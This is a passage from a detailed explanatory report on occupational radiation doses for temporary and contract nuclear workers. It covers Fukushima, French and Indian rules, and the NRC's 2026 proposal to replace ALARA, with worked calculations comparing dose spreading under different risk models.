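Iida does not give the number of workers or the length of their shifts, but the doses imply that the job took at least 74 people, the number needed if everybody had received the highest figure of 41 mSv. If TEPCO had kept each person to 20 mSv, it would have needed at least 150. If all of the 41 mSv came from this plant, it must have built up over at least three fiscal years, because nobody there has received more than 19.9 mSv in a single fiscal year since 2018.

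To illustrate the effect of shift length, suppose that the dose rate averages 5 mSv an hour and each worker may receive 1 mSv per entry, of which 0.2 mSv comes from getting in and out. Each entry then lasts 12 minutes, including just under ten minutes of useful work. If the job takes 3,000 entries, with 300 people going in ten times each, the collective dose is 3,000 person-mSv, of which 600 comes from getting in and out and 2,400 from the work.

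If the contractor then cut the allowance to 0.5 mSv per entry, only 0.3 mSv would remain for useful work. The same 2,400 person-mSv of work would take 8,000 entries of six minutes. Each entry would deliver less radiation, but the crew's total dose would rise by a third, to 4,000 person-mSv. A machine that opened the hatch would avoid most of this dose, although somebody would still have to install and repair it.

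### Pay and labour brokers

Workers often did not receive the extra pay meant to compensate them for radiation exposure. Reuters reported in October 2013 that labour brokers at Fukushima were taking part of workers' wages. It also cited a 2012 TEPCO survey in which nearly half of the workers said they were employed by one contractor and managed by another. Japanese law prohibits this arrangement, partly to stop brokers from skimming wages. Workers in that position may not know who should pay them, who is recording their dose, or who will find them other work when they reach their dose limit.

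The next month TEPCO said that it would raise the daily danger money allowance in its contracts from 10,000 to 20,000 yen per worker. TEPCO paid this money to the main contractors, so it had to pass through every layer of subcontracting before reaching the worker.

In 2011 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare found that TEPCO knew too little about its subcontractors, including how many there were and whether they trained their workers. From June that year it asked the main contractors for monthly reports on these matters. The layers of subcontracting also made medical checks hard to organise, and only 60% of the workers due for one had received it by June.

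Later inspections suggest that the reports did not solve the problem. By September 2015 the Fukushima labour bureau had inspected 724 employers involved in the plant's decommissioning, and 409 of them, or 56.5%, were breaking labour or safety law. Of the 656 violations, 406 concerned working conditions and 250 health and safety. The bureau told the employers to correct the violations. The ministry does not say how many cases involved wage skimming, and many may have been minor. Inspectors may have chosen employers they already suspected, in which case the rate for all employers would be lower.

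Many labourers worked outside the plant, removing contaminated soil from towns and farms. They had the same dose limits as plant workers, but their work had no central dose register until April 2014, when the main decontamination contractors agreed to set one up. It was to include radiation passbooks and a way to check records against the register for nuclear plants. Before that, plant operators had to rely on a new worker's papers or former employers to find out what dose he had received while clearing soil.

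### Illness claims

The authorities had accepted 17 compensation claims by October 2025. Eight were for leukaemia, one was for polycythaemia vera (a related blood disease), and two each were for cancers of the thyroid, lung, throat and colon. The ministry made the first award, for leukaemia, in October 2015. Its first award for a worker who had died was for lung cancer, in August 2018.

The criterion for leukaemia depends on the average annual dose, as it did before the accident. For the four other cancers, the ministry generally looks for at least 100 mSv in total and at least five years between first exposure and illness. It also considers other causes, such as smoking. It stresses that an award under these criteria does not prove that radiation caused the disease.

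Iida thinks the 100 mSv threshold is too high and asks the ministry to accept claims for solid cancers at lower doses. He cites a 2023 study of over 300,000 nuclear workers in Britain, France and the United States that linked such doses to cancer deaths. Rotation makes the 100 mSv threshold difficult to reach. A worker who received 20 mSv a year, TEPCO's target, would need five years to qualify, and one who received the average contract worker's 2024 dose each year would need 44.

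Far more people could meet the leukaemia criterion. Jiji Press calculated in August 2026 that over 53,000 workers at the plant had received more than 5 mSv in a year during the 15 years to March 2026. This figure appears to be the sum of 15 annual counts, since the ministry's annual figures for the first 14 years add up to about 50,100. Someone who received 6 mSv in each of four years would be counted four times, so the number of different people must be lower, perhaps much lower.

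At ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert, the 870 person-sieverts that workers received by March 2025 would eventually cause about 44 cases of cancer or heritable disease. The 17 awards cannot simply be counted towards that total, because some of those workers would have become ill without any radiation. Other workers whose cancers are caused by radiation may fall ill decades from now, or have recorded doses too low to claim.

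## Separate limits for temporary workers in France and India

France and India have separate rules for temporary workers. French law keeps short-term workers out of strong radiation fields and requires employers to offer more paid time to those who have received a high dose. India gives temporary workers a lower annual limit. In the United States and Japan, temporary workers had the same dose limits as permanent staff, and many lost their jobs once they reached them.

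### Longer contracts for higher doses in France

A French worker may receive up to 20 mSv in any twelve consecutive months, according to the labour code text published by SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society. *Article L1243-12 du Code du travail* (2022), a page from the construction industry's safety body, OPPBTP, gives an additional rule for workers on fixed-term contracts. When the contract ends, the employer scales the annual limit to the contract's length and compares it with the dose the worker received. If the dose is higher, the employer must offer to extend the contract long enough that the dose falls within the limit for the new total length.

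Suppose a worker receives 5 mSv during a one-month contract. The scaled limit for one month is 20 ÷ 12, or 1.67 mSv, so the dose is three times the limit. The scaled limit reaches 5 mSv at three months, so the employer must offer two more months. In general, a dose of d mSv requires a total contract of at least 0.6 × d months. The employer must offer a total of six months to a worker who receives 10 mSv, and a full year to one who receives 20 mSv.

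These figures assume that the worker receives no radiation during the extension. If the worker in the example kept receiving 0.5 mSv a month, the total length would have to be nearly four months instead of three. At 1.67 mSv a month or more, no extension would be long enough. The employer therefore has good reason to find the worker a job away from radiation.

The extension helps workers who have used up an allowance and have no other work, but it does not reduce the dose they have already received. The rule overrides the usual maximum length of fixed-term contracts, so an employer cannot cite that maximum as a reason not to offer an extension. The employer only has to make the offer, and a worker with another outage job waiting may well prefer to leave.

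Agency workers have a similar right, set out in OPPBTP's *Article L1251-34 du Code du travail* (2023). The agency must offer one or more new contracts, starting within three working days of the end of the last one, and the test then uses the total length of all the contracts. A laboratory may take months to produce the official dose, so an agency would probably have to rely on the electronic dosimeter to meet the deadline.

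An employer who breaks the rule on fixed-term contracts faces a fine of 3,750 euros for a first offence, according to French Business Law's English translation, *Article L1248-9 of the French Labour Code*. A repeat offence carries a fine of 7,500 euros and six months in prison. If a worker costs 3,000 euros a month to employ, a two-month extension costs 6,000 euros, so one first-offence fine would be cheaper than obeying the law, but breaking it at every outage would be much riskier.

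### The French ban in strong radiation fields

French employers may not use fixed-term or agency workers for certain particularly dangerous jobs, although the authorities can allow it in exceptional cases. *Article L4154-1 of the French Labour Code* (French Business Law) contains the ban, and *Article D4154-1* (French Business Law) lists the jobs. These include some work with asbestos, some work in radiological emergencies, and any work in a place where a person could receive 2 mSv or more in an hour. The government restated the radiation ban in 2018 to take account of changes in equipment, according to *Décret n° 2018-438 du 4 juin 2018* (2018), a summary by AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals.

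At 2 mSv an hour, a worker reaches the French annual limit in ten hours. The channel head in the earlier American example, at 20 rem (200 mSv) an hour, is at a hundred times the threshold. A French plant would need special permission to hire someone on a fixed-term or agency contract to enter it. Rotation is also most useful to a plant in fields this strong.

The ban depends on the dose rate, however short the visit. An agency worker may not spend even one minute in a field of 2 mSv an hour, which would give a dose of about 0.03 mSv. The same worker may spend ten hours in a field of 0.5 mSv an hour and receive 5 mSv, in which case only the contract-extension rule applies.

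### Permanent employees of French subcontractors

Both rules depend on the type of contract, regardless of who runs the plant. They cover a subcontractor's fixed-term workers but not its permanent employees. INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, describes a different arrangement for outside firms in its guidance on particle accelerators, in which the host company coordinates the work and the two firms must put their precautions in a written prevention plan. Such a plan can make a job safer, but it does not make exposing a worker to a high dose more expensive.

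A subcontractor's permanent fitter can therefore receive 5 mSv at each of four plants in a year, and can work in fields above 2 mSv an hour. There is a reasonable case for treating permanent employees differently, because they still have a job when the outage ends, so have no contract to extend, and are likely to be more experienced than somebody hired for a month. But their employer can also rotate them, and neither rule limits their collective dose.

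Many complaints about French nuclear work concern subcontracting in general. The sociologist Annie Thébaud-Mony argued in *L'industrie nucléaire: sous-traitance et servitude* (2000) that Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the country's nuclear plants, had shifted radiation work onto outside firms, whose managers chose people partly by how much dose they could still receive. The labour code rules answer only part of this criticism. They make it more expensive to hire someone, use up their dose allowance quickly and let them go, but they do not stop an operator from passing nearly all its high-dose work to contractors with permanent staff. In Japan, similar rules would have helped the day labourers at the bottom of the contracting system but not the salaried technicians further up.

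### India's lower annual limit

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) allows most radiation workers up to 30 mSv in a year and 100 mSv in five years. It allows temporary workers 15 mSv a year, according to its *Environmental Safety and Occupational Exposures* (2023). That is half the annual limit for most workers, but somebody who did temporary work every year could receive 75 mSv in five years, three-quarters of the five-year limit.

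The legal status of the 15 mSv figure is a little unclear. AERB called it a "dose constraint" in its report for 2019, but a limit in AERB (2021) and in the 2023 report. The difference could matter to a worker who received 16 mSv, because exceeding a constraint normally leads to a review, while exceeding a limit breaches the rules.

AERB gives the figure in these reports without a reason. *Safety in nuclear power plants in India* (Deolalikar, 2008), an article by a doctor at the Narora plant, mentions lower control limits for temporary workers, also without explaining them. The most likely reason is caution about workers whom plant managers do not know well. AERB's *Radiation Protection During Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (1998) tells managers to give temporary workers a medical check and basic training, have a qualified person supervise them closely, obtain their previous dose data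 with valid supporting documents, and keep their records separately.

A margin of 15 mSv would be useful if those documents were missing. A worker who hid one job and received 15 mSv at each of two plants would have a true dose of 30 mSv, the regular annual limit. Under a single limit of 30 mSv, the same deception could lead to 60 mSv. This is a practical argument for giving temporary workers a lower limit, even though their bodies are no more sensitive to radiation. ICRP's advice to use the same limits for everyone makes sense if the records are complete.

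### Contract workers and doses at Indian plants

India publishes a count of contract workers, but many of them may be neither temporary nor exposed to radiation. In September 2024, contractors employed 10,349 people at the operating stations of the Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL), according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Atomic Power Plants* (2024), a minister's answer to parliament. NPCIL had 8,817 permanent staff at the same sites, including some at reactors still under construction. Contract workers made up a little over half of the combined workforce, compared with more than 80% in Japan.

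AERB's dose tables do not separate temporary workers from others. In 2022, plants monitored 16,179 people, of whom 9,494 received a measurable dose. Multiplying the number of people at each plant by their average dose gives a collective dose of about 14 person-sieverts, or an average of 1.5 mSv per person with a measurable dose. The same calculation gives about 17 person-sieverts for 2021, so the collective dose fell even though the number of people monitored rose by 9%.

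The plants monitored nearly twice as many people in 2022 as NPCIL had on its permanent staff at these sites in 2024. This suggests that the plants monitor several thousand contract workers, although the tables may count some people at more than one plant.

The published dose tables for Indian power plants do not show whether any temporary worker exceeded the 15 mSv limit in 2021 or 2022, though the low average doses make it unlikely. The tables have only two dose bands, below and above 20 mSv. Nobody was in the upper band in either year, but a temporary worker who received 16 mSv would appear in the lower band with everyone else. For 2021, AERB reported only that no individual exceeded 30 mSv. For 2022, it reported that nobody exceeded "the prescribed annual dose limit", which could include the limit for temporary workers.

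Annual limits also offer little protection against accidents. On 30 May 2011, four contract workers were painting inside a duct for spent fuel at the Kakrapar plant when the control room released two bundles of fuel into it. NDTV (2011) reported that the workers received almost six times the permissible annual dose. That would be nearly 90 mSv if NDTV meant the limit for temporary workers, or nearly 180 mSv if it meant the regular limit. According to Businessworld's *4 contract workers exposed to radiation at n plant*, NPCIL said the exposure was too low to cause adverse health effects. That is a fair claim about immediate illness, but under LNT a dose of 90 mSv adds about 0.45% to a person's cancer risk. The incident became public only after the workers complained to district officials about their medical treatment.

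Contract workers at the Rawatbhata plant in Rajasthan have made broader complaints. *Irradiated Lives*, a report on an antinuclear website, describes an independent team's meeting with the head of an association of daily-rated workers, who accused the plant of criminal negligence and of violating workers' rights. The team also met one of two workers who NPCIL admitted had received too much tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can enter the body. These accounts deserve investigation, but they do not show how temporary workers' doses compare with those of permanent staff.

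### Smaller allowances and more expensive hires

The obvious objection to India's rule, and to Melville's call for lower American limits, is that a plant can respond by hiring more temporary workers. The hypothetical repair used earlier involves 500 person-mSv of useful work and an entry overhead of 1 mSv per worker. With a limit of 30 mSv each, the repair takes 18 people and the collective dose is 518 person-mSv. With a limit of 15 mSv each, it takes twice as many people, 36, but the collective dose rises by only 3%, to 536 person-mSv.

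The increase is larger if workers have to cross a high-radiation area to reach the job. If crossing it gives each worker 5 mSv, halving the limit raises the crew from 20 to 50 and the collective dose from 600 to 750 person-mSv. The average dose at Indian plants is about a tenth of the temporary limit, so few jobs there can be bringing workers close to it. For those jobs, the operator could also use regular staff, whose limit is twice as high, so they need fewer entries to do the same work.

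India has another check on larger crews. According to Deolalikar, AERB approves a yearly collective dose budget for each plant, and all operation and maintenance must stay within it. The plant proposes the budget based on its planned jobs and past doses, and must justify any dose from unplanned work. An operator who spread a job over many temporary workers would use more of this budget, so the budget can limit the total dose even when the individual limit is low. How well this works depends on how closely AERB questions the plant's proposed budget.

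The French rule on contracts affects the employer's costs instead. The table applies the rule to the same job, with an overhead of 1 mSv and a radiation field weak enough for fixed-term workers to enter. The table assumes that every worker starts on a one-month contract, accepts any extension and receives no further radiation.

| Dose per worker | Workers | Collective dose (person-mSv) | Months of employment without the rule | Months of employment with the rule |
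|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 mSv | 27 | 527 | 27 | 316 |
| 5 mSv | 125 | 625 | 125 | 375 |
| 2 mSv | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |
| 1.67 mSv | 750 | 1,250 | 750 | 750 |

An employer could avoid all extensions by keeping each worker to 1.67 mSv, but would have to pay for 750 months of work instead of the 375 needed if each worker received 5 mSv. Once doses exceed the scaled limit, the employer must offer 0.6 months of employment for every person-mSv, however many workers share the dose. The rule therefore works rather like a price on collective dose, although its text mentions only individual doses.

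The rule does not always discourage spreading. Moving from 27 workers to 125 adds 98 months of employment without the rule but only 59 with it, because the rule adds more months for the smaller crew than for the larger one. An employer hesitating over a larger crew might therefore find it easier to accept.

The French rule has a stronger effect on the choice between hiring people and reducing the radiation. If shielding halved the useful dose in the 5 mSv case, the job would need 63 workers and a collective dose of 313 person-mSv. The employer would save about 187 months of employment under the rule, compared with 62 without it. At 3,000 euros a month, that is about 561,000 euros instead of 186,000, which would pay for much more shielding. Some of the money spent on extended contracts would still have been useful, since those workers can do other jobs. A subcontractor that did the job with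 permanent staff would face none of these extra costs.

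## Control of collective dose and the 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

India sets annual budgets for a plant's collective dose, and French contract law in effect charges some employers for it. American plants have had neither, yet collective dose at US light-water reactors fell by 91% between 1981 and 2024. The nearest thing to a legal duty to reduce the total in the United States has been the ALARA rule, which the NRC proposed in July 2026 to abolish.

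### Reducing the dose instead of dividing it

In the formula S = D + N × t, adding workers raises N, and so the total dose S, but leaves D, the dose from the work itself, unchanged. Plants lowered the total by reducing radiation levels, shortening jobs and sending people in less often.

Much of the radiation during an outage comes from cobalt-60, which forms when cobalt worn from valves and other hard parts passes through the core. Plants replaced some of these parts with low-cobalt alloys and adjusted the acidity of the coolant so that less metal dissolved and settled in the pipes. Many also add a little zinc, which takes up places in the oxide layer on the pipe walls that cobalt would otherwise occupy. Adding hydrogen to the coolant protects the pipes of boiling-water reactors from cracking but sends more short-lived radioactive nitrogen into the steam, which raises dose rates near the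 turbine while the plant is running.

Before a large repair, a crew can decontaminate the pipes with chemicals that dissolve the oxide layer and carry its radioactive metal to filters. If this cuts the dose rate to a fifth, a 50 person-rem job becomes a 10 person-rem job. The crew that connects the equipment and removes the filters might receive 4 person-rem, so the collective dose falls by 36 person-rem overall.

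Installing shielding also exposes workers to some radiation. Roughly 12 mm of lead halves the gamma radiation from cobalt-60. If workers receive 2 person-rem hanging lead blankets of that thickness, the blankets are well worth installing for a 50 person-rem job, where they would save 25 person-rem. For a 3 person-rem job they would save only 1.5 person-rem, less than the installers receive, so the plant should not use them.

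Practice on full-size models, which Hoenes and colleagues recommended after Surry, shortens the time workers spend at the component. Cameras and dosimeters that transmit their readings let supervisors watch from a distance. Refuelling every 18 months instead of every 12 reduces the number of outages in three years from three to two. Remote-controlled arms took over most of the inspection and plugging that jumpers used to do in steam generators, though a worker still has to mount the arm. Newer steam generators have tubes that corrode less, so fewer need plugging.

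Planners combine these measures in a person-rem estimate for each job. If four fitters will each spend three hours in a field of 0.2 rem an hour, the estimate is 2.4 person-rem. If they have received 2 person-rem halfway through the task, each has only 0.5 rem, a tenth of the annual limit, so their individual records give no cause for concern. But the group is heading for 4 person-rem, and the supervisor can stop the job to find out whether the field is stronger than expected or the work is going slowly.

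### Official advice against adding workers

Two NRC guides from the 1970s deal directly with dose spreading. Regulatory Guide 8.8, for nuclear power plants, says that operators must keep the group's collective dose as low as reasonably achievable, as well as controlling the highest individual dose. Regulatory Guide 8.10 advises against holding the highest doses to a fraction of the limit if this means exposing more people and significantly increasing the collective dose.

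The word "significantly" leaves room for judgement. In the hypothetical repair used earlier, lowering the cap from 20 to 5 mSv increases the collective dose by 19%, which a planner might defend. Lowering it to 2 mSv increases the collective dose by 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the guide. The IAEA's workplace guide similarly makes job rotation a last resort.

The advice in these NRC guides describes acceptable ways to meet the regulations. It sets no limits, and a plant may choose another way to comply. The guides' force comes from the ALARA rule. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) says the rule was introduced in 1971. It was at first an exhortation to make every reasonable effort, and the NRC made it a firm requirement when it revised its radiation standards in 1991.

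### The fall since 1981

The NRC's figures show that plants did not achieve the lower total by spreading dose. For both years, the table counts workers separately at each plant and does not combine their records across plants.

| | 1981 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 70 | about 94 | +34% |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 54,142 | 4,903 | −91% |
| Workers with a measurable dose | 82,183 | 52,082 | −37% |
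| Average dose per worker (rem) | 0.66 | 0.09 | −86% |
| Person-rem per reactor | 773 | about 52 | −93% |
| Workers per reactor | 1,174 | about 554 | −53% |

The average dose and the number of workers both fell, so the work must have involved much less radiation. The drop per unit of electricity is even larger. The NRC puts American nuclear capacity at about 100 gigawatts in 2024. If the plants ran at 90% of that on average, workers received about 0.05 person-rem per megawatt-year, compared with 1.8 in 1980.

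It is harder to say how much of this reduction ALARA achieved. The starting point was unusually high because plants in the early 1980s were repairing steam generators and pipes and making the safety changes that the NRC had ordered after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Some of that work would have ended anyway. The total was already falling in the later 1980s, before ALARA became a firm requirement. Many of the measures that reduced dose also made money, because a plant sells more electricity when it refuels less often and its steam generator tubes don't leak.

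The Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), run jointly by the Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, collects dose data from most of the world's power reactors. Average collective dose per reactor has fallen in most of its member countries since the early 1990s. A purely American cause, such as the end of the Three Mile Island work or the 1991 rule, is therefore unlikely. But most of those countries adopted both the new technology and the optimisation principle, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

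In explaining its 2026 proposal, the NRC credits ALARA with generally leading to low overall doses, and writes that workers rarely come near the limits because of efforts "generally founded on ALARA practices". But it argues that plants took the principle too far.

### The value of a person-rem

To decide how far to reduce collective dose, a planner can assign a dollar value to each person-rem avoided. The NRC's standard value is $5,200, in 2014 dollars. The NRC calculates it by multiplying the value that society places on preventing one death by the risk of a fatal cancer per rem. At a risk of 0.0005 per rem, which the NRC uses elsewhere in the proposal, $5,200 corresponds to about $10.4 million per death prevented.

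In the hypothetical repair with a cap of 5 mSv (0.5 rem) per worker, shielding reduces the crew from 125 to 63 and the collective dose from 62.5 to about 31.3 person-rem. If the installers receive 3 person-rem, the shielding avoids a net 28 person-rem or so, worth about $147,000 at the NRC's figure. A plant using that figure should buy the shielding if it costs $100,000 and may decline if it costs $200,000.

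Because the price applies to the collective dose, it is an argument against spreading. Going from 27 workers to 125 on the unshielded job adds 9.8 person-rem, or about $51,000 worth of harm, not counting wages. The NRC's explanation oddly lists additional workers alongside shielding and robotics as measures whose cost a plant could compare with the dose they avoid. Additional workers reduce the collective dose only if they shorten the job, for example by passing tools or holding a heavy part. If they simply take turns, they add to both the cost and the collective dose.

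The figure is low by some standards. The NRC reports that American plants vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem and generally use values well above the NRC's. The French rule on contract extensions also costs more at the margin. At the wage of 3,000 euros a month assumed earlier, 0.6 months of employment per person-mSv comes to 18,000 euros per person-rem, though the employer gets some work in return.

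The NRC treats the plants' higher values as evidence of excessive caution, which is possible, but a plant may also pay more because saving a person-rem has other benefits, such as keeping a scarce welder available for the next outage or finishing the job sooner. If so, plants will keep spending the money whatever the NRC requires, but if they spend it mainly because they fear an inspector's criticism, dropping ALARA will let them stop.

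### The proposed rule

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The Department of Energy acted before the NRC did, removing ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026. The annual limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) for workers would stay. So would the linear model, because the NRC found no accepted alternative, although it wants to put less weight on the absence of a safe threshold. The agency considered a system in which a plant would only have to show that doses were below a limit, and rejected it as unsupported by the science. (Nuclear News describes this "go/no-go" system as if it were part of the proposal.)

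ALARA would disappear from the regulations and from NRC guidance. In its place would be a "graded approach to dose management", in which a plant must take stronger protective measures as a worker's dose passes set thresholds. The stated purpose is to give reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the applicable limit. The NRC offers three examples of thresholds, two of which are already in force:

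- Above an expected 0.1 rem a year, a worker must receive radiation training.
- Above 0.5 rem, the plant must monitor the worker's dose.
- Above 5 rem, the plant must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit.

These examples do not cover doses between 0.5 and 5 rem, which the most exposed workers on a big repair are likely to receive. The NRC says later guidance will add measures such as shielding and extra planning at suitable thresholds.

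Under the new special procedure, a plant could let a worker receive up to 10 rem (100 mSv) in one year by drawing on the worker's unused allowance. The amount available would be 25 rem minus the worker's total dose for the current year and the previous four. Someone who had received 4 rem in each of the previous four years and none in the current year would have 9 rem available. The plant would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and explain the risks to the worker. Minors and women who had declared a pregnancy could not take part.

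American law already lets workers receive 25 rem over five years, so the proposal would change how quickly they may receive it. A newcomer with no previous dose could receive 10 rem in the first year and, under the NRC's formula, another 10 in the second. That total of 20 rem in two years is twice what the ICRP allows in five. Newcomers would also become more useful to a plant that is short of dose allowance, since each could lawfully receive 10 rem in a year instead of 5.

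The NRC presents this procedure partly as an alternative to dose spreading. It says plants sometimes add shielding or "use additional workers to spread out the dose", and that either can take more money and time than the risk justifies. Calculations for the hypothetical repair partly support this. Raising the cap from 50 to 100 mSv cuts the crew from 11 to 6 but the collective dose only from 511 to 506 person-mSv. If workers had to cross a very strong field and the overhead were 20 mSv each, raising the cap would cut the crew from 17 to 7 and the collective dose from 840 to 640 person-mSv. That is a real reduction, but each of the seven would receive about 91 mSv and, at the ICRP's rate, an added risk of cancer or heritable disease of about 0.46%.

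Few American plants seem to need to spread dose across temporary workers. Nobody at a light-water reactor received more than 3 rem in 2024. Since 1991 the regulations have also allowed "planned special exposures" of up to twice the annual limit, and no licensee has reported using one to the NRC. The agency attributes this to the paperwork, which includes finding out a worker's lifetime dose, but a lack of demand is at least as good an explanation.

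The proposal would also require Agreement States to adopt the new duty in essentially identical words and remove ALARA, so a state could not keep the old requirement for its own radiography firms. The NRC also wants the same multiyear rule everywhere so that people can work in several states in one year. A plant would then have to rely on five years of records from other employers before approving a dose above 5 rem.

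The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July, according to the National Law Review, and comments closed on 31 August. Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that more than 550 people joined a meeting on 10 August and that staff ran out of time for questions. The NRC refused requests for a longer comment period because of the executive order's timetable. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Some details could still change, as the NRC dropped parts of another proposal under the same order before publishing the final version of that rule on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

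### Arguments over the change

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the proposal as removing "unnecessary ambiguity" while the agency's "radiation dose limits remain unchanged" (NRC, 2026). His best argument is that ALARA never defined when a plant had done enough. The NRC says that a test of reasonableness gradually became an expectation that a plant would use any available means of reducing dose, however small the benefit, and that inspectors could enforce this inconsistently. A designer of a new reactor cannot easily estimate the cost of meeting that expectation. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks companies building smaller ones could move faster.

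Weaker protection would also last longest in new reactors, because a designer chooses the alloys, wall thickness and space around each valve once, and maintenance crews work with those choices for decades. Pricing dose at the design stage could work well, provided the designer counts every worker who will ever service the valve.

The NRC could have clarified ALARA without removing it. In 2021 it rejected petitions to drop the principle, explaining that a plant complies by taking reasonable measures and need not reach the lowest possible dose. The agency says this is still true, but that another clarification would not permanently solve the problem. It does not show that it has tried the obvious clarification of keeping ALARA and publishing the $5,200 figure as a stopping point.

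Two health physicists gave Nuclear News mixed verdicts on the proposal. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agrees that people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA. He thinks the proposal broadly fits current science but ignores important studies that support LNT. The NRC estimates that the change would save industry $9.53 million a year, the NRC itself $704,000 and state regulators $244,000. Bahadori calls these savings "quite small" and points out that workers who received slightly more dose, or felt less safe, might demand higher pay.

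The NRC values each person-rem at $5,200, so savings of $10.5 million a year are equivalent to about 2,000 person-rem a year, ignoring inflation. By this measure, if the change increased the collective dose of all licensees' workers by more than that, the harm would outweigh the savings. Light-water reactors' total in 2024 was such that 2,000 person-rem would be about 41% of it. An increase that large seems unlikely at existing plants in the near future, but it would still leave their total far below that of the 1980s and could happen without anyone exceeding 5 rem.

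Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, an ICRP member, supports the graded approach but doubts that it removes subjectivity. She would require individual monitoring from 0.1 rem a year instead of 0.5. She also objects to raising the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. Present law also allows a worker to receive 5 rem every year for a whole career, regardless of lifetime dose. However, it requires a lifetime dose history before a planned special exposure, which the new procedure does not.

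She worries most that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make their consent less free. The jumpers and the Japanese day labourers show that this is realistic. The new procedure requires a plant to tell workers about the risk, but a person who needs the money may agree anyway.

### Whether a duty to limit the total would remain

The NRC's roughly 120-page explanation of the rule does not appear to use the term "collective dose", though it quotes the IAEA's definition of optimisation, which includes keeping down the number of people exposed. The NRC then says that a plant satisfies this principle by complying with the regulations. But complying with individual limits is poor evidence that anyone has considered how many people are exposed.

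The graded approach would not fill the gap either, because its thresholds depend on each individual's dose. In the hypothetical repair, the crew of 500 has the highest collective dose, but each member receives only 0.2 rem, which exceeds only the first of the NRC's three example thresholds. (Under the present rules, the plant would have to monitor them anyway because they enter a high-radiation area.) If the later guidance calls for stronger measures only at individual doses of 1 or 2 rem, a plant could avoid them by hiring more people.

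In discussing the public, the NRC recognises that a given dose has a larger potential health impact when more people receive it, and it expects to favour requests for higher public limits that affect few people. Under the linear model, the potential health impact also grows with the number of workers who receive a given dose.

The price of $5,200 per person-rem remains, and it does apply to collective dose. It would appear only in guidance, as one acceptable method, and the NRC describes it mainly as grounds for declining a protective measure that costs too much. The NRC's explanation includes no duty to buy a measure that costs less than this price once individual doses are safely within the limit.

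The $100,000 of shielding in the earlier example avoids $147,000 worth of dose, so it passes the NRC's test. It also lets the plant hire 62 fewer workers. If each costs $1,000 to train and pay, the plant saves $62,000 in labour and loses $38,000 overall. Under ALARA, an inspector could ask why the plant had not bought the shielding. The proposed rule would let the plant skip it, hire the extra 62 people and keep everyone at a tenth of the annual limit. Existing plants may continue their ALARA programmes voluntarily, and many probably will, but managers who want the shielding would have to justify the $38,000 net cost without a regulatory requirement.

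## Whether spreading a dose changes the total harm

The NRC values every person-rem at $5,200, whether one worker receives it or ten share it. Using the same value for every person-rem makes sense only if cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, as the linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes. If it doesn't, dividing a dose among more people could change the total harm even when the collective dose stays the same.

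### One repair under three curves

A dose-response curve gives the added risk of cancer for each size of dose. Take the hypothetical repair used earlier, with 500 person-mSv of useful work, and three invented curves that differ only in how they treat the first 10 mSv a person receives:

- On the linear curve, every millisievert adds a risk of 0.005%, which is ICRP's 5% per sievert.
- On the threshold curve, the first 10 mSv are harmless and each further millisievert adds 0.005%.
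- On the steeper curve, each of the first 10 mSv adds 0.01% and each further one adds 0.005%.

The last three columns give the expected number of cases in the whole crew.

| Workers | Entry overhead each (mSv) | Dose each (mSv) | Collective dose (person-mSv) | Linear | Threshold | Steeper at low doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 500 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.050 |
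| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1 | 51 | 510 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 600 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.150 |

With no overhead dose, spreading the work across 100 workers instead of 10 leaves the expected harm unchanged on the linear curve, eliminates it on the threshold curve and raises it by two-thirds on the steeper curve. If each worker also receives an overhead dose of 1 mSv, using 1,000 workers instead of 10 nearly triples the expected harm on the linear curve and multiplies it by almost five on the steeper curve.

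Even with a threshold, spreading can increase the total harm if the overhead is large. Suppose each worker receives 20 mSv just crossing a hot area to reach the job. A crew of 20 would receive 45 mSv each, and the threshold curve gives 0.035 expected cases. A crew of 100 would receive 25 mSv each, and the expected number rises to 0.075.

The table also starts every worker from zero dose. Suppose a plant has to give 5 mSv to either a fitter who has already received 40 mSv or a newcomer who has received none. On the linear curve, the choice makes no difference to the total harm. On the threshold curve, the newcomer takes on no risk, so hiring people for their unused dose allowance reduces the total harm. On the steeper curve, the newcomer takes on twice as much risk as the fitter would, so the same policy increases the total harm.

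All three curves count only the dose from work. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, puts the average American's dose from natural and human-made sources at about 6.2 mSv a year. If a 100 mSv threshold applied to a person's lifetime dose from all sources, the average American would pass it at about age 16, and every later dose at work would count in full. Arguments for a threshold therefore usually rely on the dose arriving slowly, which gives cells time to repair some of the damage.

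### The INWORKS study

The best evidence on slow, low doses comes from nuclear workers. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), which followed 309,932 people in France, Britain and the United States for a total of 10.7 million person-years. Of these workers, 28,089 died of solid cancers, meaning tumours rather than cancers of the blood.

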